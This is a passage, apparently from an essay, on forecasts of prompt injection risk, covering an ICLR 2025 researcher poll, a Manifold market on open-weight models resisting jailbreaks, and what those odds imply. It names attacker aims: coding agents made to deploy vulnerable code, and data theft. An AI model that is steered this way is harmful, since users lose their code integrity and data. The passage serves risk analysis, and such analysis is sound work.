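Experts have given their views, but in a form that is hard to score. Jagielski's *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* grouped researchers at a machine learning conference by the harm they expected from prompt injection. Eleven expected attackers to make coding agents deploy vulnerable code, and eleven expected data theft. The first group included Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who later helped break the twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

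Manifold has one unresolved market that includes prompt injection, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, based on a question from Carlini. In September 2025, traders gave a leading model with downloadable weights a 22% chance of reliably resisting both jailbreaks and prompt injection by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Very few people had traded on it, so these numbers are less informative than a typical market price.

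The traders' probabilities imply that if no model meets the standard by January 2027, the chance they give to one doing so by 2030 should fall from 83% to (83 − 51)/(100 − 51), or about 65%.

The forecast is less optimistic than it looks, because its standard is fairly low. Carlini gave Linux, Chrome, Word and PDF viewers as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks, and he did not require perfect security. Linux and Chrome still have memory corruption flaws, so a model could meet this standard while prompt injection remained possible. The traders were in effect betting that prompt injection would get good mitigations, as memory corruption did, which is a much weaker claim than that someone will find an equivalent of Rust.
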